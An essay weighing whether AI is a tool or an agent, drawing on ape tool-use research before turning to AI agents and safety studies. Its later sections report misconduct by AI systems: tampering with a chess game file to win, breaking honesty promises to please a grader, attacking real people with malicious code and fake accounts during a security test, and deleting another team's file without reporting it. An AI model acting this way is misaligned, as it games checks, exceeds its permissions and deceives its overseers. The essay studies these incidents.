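Some people would accept all these results and still say the machine isn't really creative. They might argue that it has no experiences to express or can't appreciate what it has made. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, regards this as a philosophical question with no clear answer. People can say that a proof is new, or that nobody told the machine how to find it, without settling that question.

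### Who chose the problem

A defender of the tool view can accept that machines find new solutions but reply that people chose the problems. Riemann posed his question in 1859, and people gave OpenAI's model its list of about 4,000 problems. People also chose the tests of success when they invented the rules of Go and decided what counts as a valid proof. On this view, the machine is original only in the way a very good search is, and the important decisions are about what to search for.

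This is a good objection, because choosing a problem can be the most original part of research. But many employed scientists don't choose their own problems either. A chemist at a drug company works on a disease that her employer has selected, and regulators decide what evidence will show that a drug works. If she thinks of a molecule that nobody had considered, she is still the one who thought of it, even though the company's directors decided to pay for the search and the company may own the patent.

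The comparison is imperfect because the chemist can tell her employer that it has picked the wrong disease, and she can resign and work on another. She also has interests of her own, which led her into chemistry. A new proof by an AI system gives no evidence about whether the system could have comparable aims of its own.

Choosing the problem and the test also gives people less control over the answer than it might seem. Whoever compiled OpenAI's list knew every problem on it but could not have predicted which ones the model would solve or how.

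## Great apes, tool use and general problem solving

A zookeeper who leaves a banana outside a chimpanzee's cage is in much the same position as whoever compiled that list. The keeper sets the problem, and the chimpanzee works out how to get the fruit, perhaps with a stick. Some supporters of the agent view argue that AI is more like the chimpanzee than the stick. Their argument has three premises:

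1. Apes use tools because they can solve new problems, and not because they have a separate instinct for each tool.
2. Humans came to dominate the other apes through this general ability, and not through any one tool.
3. AI researchers are building the ability itself.

If all three are true, AI belongs with tool users, not tools. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes a worrying consequence that he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share ancestors that lived millions of years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet only a few hundred thousand remain, and their survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. Russell asks whether humans could keep their own power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

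### Sultan and the two rods

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler was studying chimpanzees in the Canary Islands when the First World War stranded him there with nine of them, according to Gould and Gould in *Kohler's Research on the Mentality of Apes*. He set them problems in which they couldn't reach food directly. A chimpanzee would typically jump at a hanging banana, give up, look from the fruit to the objects in the enclosure, and try something new. Several stacked crates and climbed up.

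Köhler's own account, *The Mentality of Apes*, describes a more famous experiment with a chimpanzee named Sultan. Sultan had two hollow bamboo rods, one thin enough to fit inside the other, and the fruit lay just beyond the reach of either. He dragged a box to the bars, which didn't help. He then pushed one rod along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit, but he couldn't pull the fruit in that way. Köhler put a finger into the opening of one rod as a hint, but Sultan ignored it. After more than an hour, Köhler stopped the experiment and left a keeper to watch.

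Sultan solved the problem within five minutes. He was sitting on the box, playing with the rods, when he happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thin one into the thick one, ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana. When the rods came apart he joined them again, and he collected all the fruit without stopping to eat any. Eleven days later he joined three tubes to reach something farther away, and he took the long pole apart when it got in his way. Köhler once gave him a thick tube that was closed at both ends. Sultan turned it round, looked at the other end and dropped it without trying to join anything. When he had a tube and a board slightly too wide for it, he chewed the edges of the board to make it fit.

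An instinct for one tool can't easily explain all this. But Köhler mentions that chimpanzees constantly poke straws and sticks into holes in play, so Sultan may have joined the rods out of habit and only then noticed what he had made. The psychologist Paul Schiller later found that chimpanzees fit sticks together even when there is no food to reach. Another psychologist, Robert Epstein, taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When he hung the banana out of reach, they pushed the box underneath it and climbed up. What looks like a flash of insight may therefore be a new combination of old habits, which is still a way of solving a new problem.

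An animal can have some ability to solve new problems without being good at it. Rana, the chimpanzee Köhler considered the least gifted, held two short sticks end to end in her hand so that they looked like one long stick, and tried to climb it. She seems to have grasped that she needed a longer stick, but not that it had to hold together.

### Counting tools across the primates

In *Social Intelligence, Innovation, and Enhanced Brain Size in Primates* (2002), Simon Reader and Kevin Laland gathered 607 reports of tool use by primates, 533 of innovation and 445 of social learning. Innovation is finding a new solution to a problem, and social learning is acquiring a skill or information from another animal. On the Japanese island of Koshima in 1953, for example, a young macaque began washing potatoes, and several members of her troop later did the same. Reader and Laland found that species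 with more reports of these behaviours tended to have larger "executive" brain regions.

*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) extended the count to 62 species, using more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years. It added measures of tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). Because researchers write far more about chimpanzees than about most monkeys, the team used the number of articles about each species to estimate how many reports to expect, then scored the species on how far it exceeded or fell short of that number. They also removed most cases that fitted two categories, such as a newly invented use of a tool, because these would have made the measures look more closely related than they were.

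They then used principal component analysis to find the single score that captured the most variation across all five measures. If the five abilities were unrelated, this score would account for only about a fifth of the variation. It accounted for 65 per cent, and its correlations with the individual measures ranged from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use. The pattern was much the same without the great apes. Species with high scores also did better in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

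This supports premise 1, because if each tool had its own instinct, we would have no reason to expect tool users to be good at deceiving one another as well. Reader and colleagues also mention rooks, which use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. It would be odd for rooks to have an instinct for tools they don't use in the wild. But Reader and colleagues admit that correlations can neither prove nor rule out separate mental modules, since several modules could have evolved together.

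Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, notes that chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of tool use in primates. When researchers adjust for how closely species are related, brain size explains only 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in the cognitive measures. Gorillas seldom use tools, but by 2011 observers had recently seen a few wild ones do so. Reader and colleagues (2011) predicted that gorillas in general would prove capable of tool use in the right circumstances.

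### What lemurs can do

A later study casts doubt on the idea of a single general ability. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave three lemur species the Primate Cognition Test Battery, 16 tasks that other researchers had already given to apes and monkeys. Ten tasks concern the physical world, such as keeping track of food under cups that someone moves. The other six concern social skills, such as telling which cup a person is trying to reach.

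The smallest of the three, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse than the apes overall on the physical tasks, but about as well on the social ones. On the tasks about other individuals' attention and intentions, ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs did better than orangutans. If one general ability grew with brain size, lemurs should have done worse than apes at everything.

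In the tool task, the animal had to rake in food with a stick. Chimpanzees were good at this, but only one lemur managed it. With the tool task excluded, the differences between species on cause-and-effect problems mostly disappeared. Fichtel and colleagues consider the task an unfair comparison because lemurs and many monkeys can't grip a stick precisely. Lemurs did better than chance at picking the tool that would work, although nobody has seen them use tools in the wild. Apes may therefore use more tools partly because they have better hands.

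This evidence has limits. Fichtel and colleagues tested only 9 to 27 lemurs of each species on most tasks, and they don't suggest that lemurs are as intelligent as apes. Some fish and insects have shown basic skills like those the physical tasks test, so these tasks may be too easy to show which species is most intelligent. The reports that Reader and colleagues collected cover harder problems, but they depend on what observers happened to notice and publish. Together, the studies suggest that apes have a flexible ability that isn't tied to any one tool, along with some more specialised abilities. Reader and colleagues also suspect that intelligence is something between one general process and many separate modules.

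### Can an ape make a knife?

Knives offer another test of premise 1. Early humans cut with flakes, which are sharp pieces struck from a larger stone called a core. Nobody has reported wild apes cutting with stone, so researchers have given captive apes a core, a hammer and a box of food that they could open by cutting a rope or a membrane.

The first attempts to teach apes to make stone tools succeeded. In the early 1970s, an orangutan named Abang learned to strike flakes from a stone and cut a rope with them. In the 1990s, the bonobo Kanzi did the same and invented his own method, throwing the stone hard against the floor. But both apes had grown up in close contact with people and had watched people make flakes, and a keeper had once guided Abang's hand through the cutting. These experiments therefore don't show what apes would do without help.

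In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) tested eleven chimpanzees at a Norwegian zoo and a Zambian sanctuary without giving any demonstrations. At least eight had grown up with their mothers and not among people. None made a flake. They evidently wanted the food, because they tried to open the boxes of food with their hands, teeth, sticks and bits of plastic. When eight received a ready-made flake, they handled it for a total of 33 seconds and never used it on the box.

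Untrained capuchin monkeys had done better in an earlier experiment, in which 6 of 11 made flakes and 3 of 15 used them. Bandini and colleagues used these figures to calculate how likely their own result was. If each chimpanzee had the capuchins' 54 per cent chance of making a flake, the chance that all eleven would fail is 0.46^11, or about 1 in 5,000. If each had a 20 per cent chance of using a flake, the chance that none would do so is 0.8^11, or about 9 per cent. Counting only the eight chimpanzees that received a ready-made flake, it is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. The study is therefore much better evidence that chimpanzees don't make flakes unaided than that they can't use them.

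In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn...*, Bandini and Tennie (2023) then gave four of the same chimpanzees more and more help. Bandini cut the rope with a kitchen knife, traded flakes with the chimpanzees, dropped a stone on a core to break pieces off, and finally showed them the whole process by hand. In 30 hours of testing, none of them made or used a flake. One female, Cleo, pushed down on the rope with a whole core, but its tip was too blunt to cut.

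*Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours* (Motes-Rodrigo, McPherron and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of five orangutans. Loui, a seven-year-old male, held a human-made stone flake in his mouth and used it to pierce a membrane, without having been shown how. In a later test, he pulled a stone core off its platform and beat it on the floor until three sharp pieces came off. He could have traded them for grapes, as he had done with other flakes, but he left them where they fell. Molly, a young female who had watched at least 27 demonstrations, struck a core in the right place but didn't break it. She also broke chips off a concrete hammer. At least two were sharp enough to cut the rope used in the tests, but she only licked and sniffed them.

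| Animals | Help from people | Made sharp pieces | Used one on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abang, an orangutan | demonstrations, and once a guiding hand | yes | yes |
| Kanzi, a bonobo | language training and demonstrations | yes | yes |
| Capuchins | no demonstrations | 6 of 11 | 3 of 15 |
| Eleven chimpanzees (2021) | no demonstrations | none | none |
| Five orangutans (2022) | demonstrations for three of them | two, apparently while playing or exploring | one, with a human-made flake |
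| Four of the same chimpanzees (2023) | increasing help, up to full demonstrations | none | none |

Wild apes may not need flakes. Bandini and Tennie report the common explanation that chimpanzees' teeth are generally sharp enough for all the cutting they do. People have smaller teeth, so they have more use for a blade. The adult orangutans could also tear the membrane open by hand, even after the researchers had strengthened it.

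Good teeth can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chimpanzees tried their teeth on the boxes and failed. Bandini and Tennie suggest other reasons. The chimpanzees may have been too old to learn, since young wild chimpanzees need three to five years to master the two-handed movements for cracking nuts. They may have lost interest, or they might have paid more attention to another chimpanzee than to a person.

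These failures show that general ability is only part of the explanation, but they don't refute premise 1, since someone can be good at solving problems and still miss a particular solution. Capuchins tend to bang unfamiliar objects on hard surfaces, which can produce flakes, so a monkey can do better at this task than an ape that uses a wider range of tools. Upbringing seems to matter too, since Kanzi's achievements probably depended a lot on the people who had taught him.

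### Tool-using insects

Some animals use tools without much general ability. *Habitual stone-tool-aided extractive foraging in white-faced capuchins, Cebus capucinus* links tool use in primates to generalised problem solving, but notes exceptions among other animals. Certain digger wasps pack down the soil over their nests with a pebble held in their jaws, but as far as anyone knows, they don't use the pebble to solve any other problem. Some ants soak up liquid food with bits of leaf or soil and carry the bits home.

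Jensen Huang said AI is a worker because it uses tools, and Tim O'Reilly replied that Amazon's website also uses other programs. The website is like the wasp, because its programmers decided in advance which program it would use at each point. The ape argument applies only to systems that can find a suitable tool for a problem nobody prepared them for.

### Why humans came out ahead

Premise 2 is that humans dominate the other apes because of the same general ability. Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2007 to compare two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Fichtel and colleagues report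 that the children's advantage was especially clear in social learning, where a person shows how to get a reward out of a transparent tube, for instance by shaking it or pushing a stick inside.

The result suggests that people are unusually good at learning from each other, rather than at solving physical problems alone. No one could work out alone how to make a rifle from iron ore, but someone who wants one can rely on centuries of other people's work.

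Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but perhaps in a different way. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* distinguishes imitation, copying how someone does a thing, from emulation, aiming for the same result by any method. Chimpanzees may rely mainly on emulation, though researchers disagree about this. A chimpanzee could probably also work out many of its skills alone, given enough time. A technique that nobody could rediscover alone would soon disappear unless others copied it fairly exactly.

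Researchers still disagree about whether better problem solving or tool use came first. As *Simulation and social network analysis provide insight into the acquisition of tool behaviour...* explains, supporters of the "cognitive niche" hypothesis think genetic changes made our ancestors better at solving problems and that tools followed. Others think social learning could have built up knowledge over generations without those genetic changes.

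Herrmann's comparison has weaknesses too. The demonstrator was a person, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes weren't. The children were also toddlers, and adult humans can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee could, although schooling and ideas learned from others account for some of that. It may be a mistake to separate social learning from physical problem solving at all, since social learning correlated with tool use and innovation in the study by Reader and colleagues.

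One very clever person alone in a forest wouldn't dominate the local gorillas, so one very clever machine might not dominate people. This comparison supports the tool view less than it first seems to, because a large language model learns from an enormous body of human writing. Farrell and colleagues call such models cultural technologies for this reason, and they meant this as a reason not to regard the models as agents. But if shared knowledge gave humans their advantage over gorillas, AI starts with much of that advantage. It doesn't automatically have people's cooperation, however. Humans cleared forests with the help of companies, armies and governments, and an AI system would have to get similar help from people or from other machines.

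### AI agents and their tools

Sultan had to look around his cage for something useful, but an AI agent usually gets a list of tools, such as web search and email, with a short description of each. To use a tool, the model writes its name and the details the tool needs, such as search terms. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then chooses the next step. A 2026 study covered about 177,000 of these tools.

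Agents can also make tools. If someone asks an agent to sort 4,000 photographs by where she took them, and none of its listed tools does that, the agent can write a short program, run it, notice that it fails on photographs with no location, and correct it. This is closer to Sultan chewing the board until it fitted than to picking up a stick.

Sorting photographs is a familiar job, though, and the training data contain many similar programs. Testing general problem solving requires problems that are new to the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. When the test came out, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

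Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

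The people who adapted the setup may have done part of the model's work. Researchers who study apes face the same problem. They shaped the cores so that a chimpanzee could strike flakes without a precise grip, and Fichtel and colleagues thought the raking task was unfair to animals that can't hold a stick properly. Whether an adaptation is fair depends on what it supplies. Software that presents the game in a form the model can read easily is like a stick that fits a lemur's hand, while software that explained the rules would be more like the keeper guiding Abang's hand. This problem doesn't affect the scores of 70 and 79 per cent, which came from the standard setup.

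Success at these games may not carry over to other problems, because developers have known since March what kind of test it is and could have trained their models on similar games. But these companies' models also write software and prove previously unproved theorems, so their ability clearly isn't limited to one test. Premise 3 is now largely true for problems that a system can tackle on a computer. These results are much weaker evidence about problems that require hands, which were the kind Sultan solved best.

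### An ability without needs of its own

The main weakness in the comparison is that Sultan wanted the banana. Apes evolved needs of their own, such as food and safety, and they solve problems to meet them. Every experiment with apes depends on this motivation. The researchers had to find out whether each group preferred peanuts, yogurt or grapes, and the work stopped when the animals lost interest. In the 2023 experiment, the four chimpanzees spent only about 16 per cent of the testing time handling the box and the stones. Two of the orangutans at the British zoo spent much of their time keeping their infants away from the equipment.

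A defender of the tool view can accept all three premises and still deny that the gorilla problem follows. Humans displaced gorillas because they wanted land, timber and meat for themselves. Companies train AI systems to serve the purposes of the people who make and use them, and an AI agent doesn't get hungry or have young to look after. On this view, AI researchers are building systems with an ape's ability to solve problems but no wants of their own, so the systems have no reason to take anything for themselves.

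This is a strong reply to anyone who pictures AI as a rival species. It is a weaker defense of the comparison with a knife, because Sultan's needs explain what he was trying to get, but his ability explains how he got it. Someone else can set the goal and leave the method to the problem solver, as a shepherd does with a sheepdog. People bred dogs from wolves over thousands of years by keeping the useful ones, which is a little like training a model. The shepherd decides where the sheep should go, but the dog picks its own path around them and reacts when a ewe breaks away, before the shepherd has noticed.

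Breeding didn't remove dogs' own needs, and some sheepdogs chase sheep without being told to. Whether training leaves AI systems with unwanted aims is a separate question, which we can't answer from the evidence about apes.

The gorilla problem could also arise in a different form even if AI systems want nothing. Most loggers want timber and have nothing against gorillas. If a logging company used AI agents to plan roads and find buyers, the gorillas would still lose their forest, whatever the agents wanted. Similarly, groups of people with far better AI problem solvers might be able to outcompete everyone else, even if the systems always served their makers' purposes.

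Gorillas' ancestors had no say in how humans evolved, but people can choose which AI systems to build, test them first and limit what they can reach. Keepers at the zoo in Norway limit what orangutans can reach by regularly clearing stones from their outdoor enclosure, so that the animals can't throw them at visitors. This works because the keepers have a good idea of what an orangutan can do with a stone. It is harder to list the dangerous objects for an AI agent that can write new programs for itself.

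## Whether an AI system can have aims that diverge from its user's

A knife can slip and cut the person holding it, but it doesn't pursue anything, so a firmer grip and a sharper blade prevent most accidents. An orangutan may want to throw stones when its keepers don't want it to, so they clear stones from its enclosure. If an AI system pursues something its user doesn't want, precautions are harder to choose than they are for a knife, because the system may find a way around them.

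### What counts as an aim

We can say a system has an aim if it finds another route to the same result when something blocks the first one. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it leaves open the disputed question of whether machines can want anything.

The psychologist William James gave the classic illustration of having an aim in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed over it and stay there, whereas Romeo, drawn to Juliet, gets past a wall by climbing it or finding another way round. Water is a harder case, because a dammed river may also reach the sea by a new course. But water only runs downhill and collects behind whatever stops it, while Romeo can walk away from Juliet to fetch a ladder.

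The AI agent that booked the trip to Lisbon had an aim by this definition, since it went through Porto when direct flights cost too much. The customer had the same aim. A system's aim diverges from its user's if the system pursues a result the user doesn't want, or pursues one the user does want by means the user would forbid.

Harari's comparison of AI to mercenaries requires only that an AI system behave as if it had aims that diverge from its user's, because a king would lose his country to soldiers who behaved as if they wanted it, whatever they felt.

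### Malfunctions, mistakes and divergent aims

A circular saw can kick back towards its user when the wood pinches the blade. Many saws have a metal plate behind the blade that keeps the cut open. Removing the cause of kickback removes the danger, because kickback is a malfunction and the saw has no aim that it could pursue in some other way.

An AI system can also cause harm by mistake while trying to do what people asked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, though it was checking its own models and used Claude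 for part of the review.

A chess experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, fits neither description. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts how the researchers told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine the models couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but in 88 per cent of its runs it tampered with the game's software, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Ward writes that nothing malfunctioned in the experiment.

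The researchers asked o3 to win at chess. Most people who ask for that mean a win by the rules, and they expect whoever they ask to know it. Like most instructions, theirs was incomplete. o3 arguably did exactly what they asked, but in a way that defeated the point of the game.

We can often tell a mistake from a divergent aim by correcting the system's information. A system that was only mistaken should then stop the unwanted behavior, while one with a divergent aim will continue, or try another route if someone blocks the first.

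Sometimes an AI system's aims diverge from its user's because someone else chose them. If a shopping agent steers customers towards its maker's own products, it works against the customers, but it does so because the company chose that aim. The tool view fits this case well, but it fits less well when neither the user nor the maker chose the aim.

### Asimov's laws for tools

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented the Three Laws of Robotics for his stories. A robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. In a 1981 essay, *The Three Laws*, Asimov argued that similar laws already apply to every tool. A tool must be safe to use, which is why knives have handles. It must do its job, as long as it can do so safely. It must stay intact during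 use, unless the job or safety requires it to be destroyed, as when a fuse burns out.

On this account, building safe robots continues what cutlers have always done. But a robot that must avoid harming people has to work out what would harm them, while a knife's handle protects the user's hand without recognising it. In *Runaround* (1942), Asimov imagined how this could go wrong. A robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. Its makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, its drives to obey and to protect itself balance, so it runs in circles until a man puts himself at risk and the first law takes over. Each law works as its designers intended, but together they produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

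### Tool AI and agent AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a review of a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that leaves people to decide whether to act. He called this tool AI and gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent and a tool can both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could be built as a tool, and that this would be much safer than building it as an agent.

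Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that deciding what the system should report is hard. An ambitious plan has too many consequences to list. To pick out the ones people would care about, the system needs a model of what matters to them, and building that model is much of the difficulty of building a safe agent. Google Maps avoids this problem because drivers care mainly about time and distance.

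Suppose a ministry asks for the cheapest way to end a food shortage. The system recommends importing grain and reports the cost and the number of people it will feed, but doesn't mention that the imports will bankrupt local farmers. The ministry approves the plan, which causes a second shortage two years later. A person made the final decision, but without the information they needed.

The essayist Gwern Branwen raised an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its report, a large advantage in fast work such as trading shares. Branwen argued that agents will also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. If so, a company that sells only tools will lose customers to one that sells agents.

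On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen said it was very hard to imagine AI systems remaining "merely tools". His example was flash crashes, sudden falls in financial markets in which automated trading seems to play a part, such as the one in 2010. The trading programs weren't agents in the full human sense, but they had goals of a kind and could move enormous sums. Nielsen also doubted that there is any clear criterion for being just a tool.

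Branwen's prediction has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents. This suggests that few companies will voluntarily stop at tool AI, though it doesn't show that nobody can build a useful tool AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, accepts that diagnosis and wants governments to step in. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues for building "tool AI" instead of systems meant to replace people. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he compared a good tool to a hammer, which "doesn't go off and do crazy stuff". He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car, for example, needs autonomy but not expertise in nuclear physics.

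Aguirre thinks companies want the combination because it would let them sell replacements for workers. In his example, an employer who pays a software engineer $150,000 to $200,000 a year could instead pay $20,000 for an AI system. His institute published a letter in 2023 asking developers to pause for six months, and none did.

His proposal is less strict than Karnofsky's because it allows a machine to act by itself in a narrow field. It would permit self-driving cars but exclude most AI agents now on sale, which are useful largely because they can do many kinds of work without supervision.

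### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to build a general, intelligent system with no aims. They think AI systems acquire unplanned aims in two ways. A model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as the drive to stay alive. Developers then often reward a model for how its answers affect the people who evaluate them, which can teach it to influence people, for example through flattery, rather than inform them.

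Their predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true. It starts with a prior, P₀, which gives a probability to each statement before it has seen any evidence, and it learns from a fixed dataset, D. Its answer to a question about statement y in context x should come close to the probability that Bayes's rule gives:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Developers should never let a system's training depend on what happens after people use its answers. Suppose they reward a system whenever its forecasts come true, and it forecasts a run on a bank. Savers read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the forecast comes true and the system is rewarded. After enough training, it may learn to forecast bank runs because the forecasts cause them. If developers instead compare its answers only with a fixed record of past events, it gets no reward for causing a bank run.

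The dataset also has to separate facts from things people said. If someone writes online that they would do anything to avoid dying, the data should record that a person wrote this on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why someone would write it, and doesn't learn to speak as if it felt the same way.

On this reasoning, an AI system can use tools without acquiring aims. Ordinary code around the predictor can call other software and carry out actions, but people can read and check that code. The results of those actions never feed back into the predictor's training. Before the system acts, the code uses the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause specific harms, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

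Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. Suppose a harmful plan would get through only if the predictor underestimated the danger on 20 questions, with a one in ten chance of doing so on each. If the errors were independent, all 20 would occur about once in 10²⁰ cases. But errors often aren't independent, because one gap in the data can cause many of them. The proof doesn't cover harm from such errors, or from people who deliberately misuse the predictor.

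The design would also need a method for distinguishing claims from facts, and Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must achieve. Yudkowsky's objection partly applies too, since somebody has to decide which harms the code should check for. And if Branwen is right, a predictor that can't learn from the results of its own actions will fall behind agents that can.

### Learning to please the grader

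*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training on rewards can produce an aim nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

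Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They repeated the experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in the same training.

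| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model was honest or dishonest depending on which it predicted the grader would reward. Both behaviours served to win the grader's approval, so by the behavioural definition the model had the aim of pleasing its grader. Højmark and colleagues don't say whether it sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In one transcript, which they chose because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but the model, having seen that the grader rewarded even ones, disregarded the request.

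These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product OpenAI's customers used. The tendency also varied from task to task. The comparison between stages matters more because it suggests that the aim grew stronger during ordinary training to make the model more capable.

Supporters of the tool view can point out that people built the grader, chose to train on its scores, found the problem, and can now measure it. But nobody at OpenAI chose to make the model side with a grader against the company's own leadership. Fei-Fei Li's statement that the values of tools are human values doesn't explain where this preference came from, unless "human values" includes the unintended results of human choices.

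### The test in July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI systems can do. In July 2026, it gave several models a security exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. That leaves one case in the 79 runs with other models.

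In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). No real-world harm resulted.

AISI had made several errors beforehand. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that AISI said this pushed the models towards other approaches. The testers hadn't told the models not to deceive people because they hadn't realised that models with safety training would need that instruction.

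All this supports the tool view's claim that people are responsible for the conditions in which a machine runs. But the broken task also accidentally tested for aims. When the intended way to complete it was blocked, some agents found other ways that nobody had authorised, whereas a saw that can't get through a steel bar stops cutting.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, which would make the attack a mistake like the earlier four. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the exercise. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking the people weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't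 make attacks less common.

This is fairly good evidence that the attacks weren't a simple mistake, but the replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such attacks as important evidence, because the same reasoning had led the model to attack real people in July. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

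Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, it may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

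One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from testing 20 models on the same 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

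| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the scores for Astra and Neon, and Faisal reports the others. Small gaps between scores could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, for example, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance.

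This spread supports the view that AI can remain a controllable tool. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so capability doesn't make cheating unavoidable. Two of Google's models are 55 points apart, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over the rate, though the scores don't show which of their methods worked.

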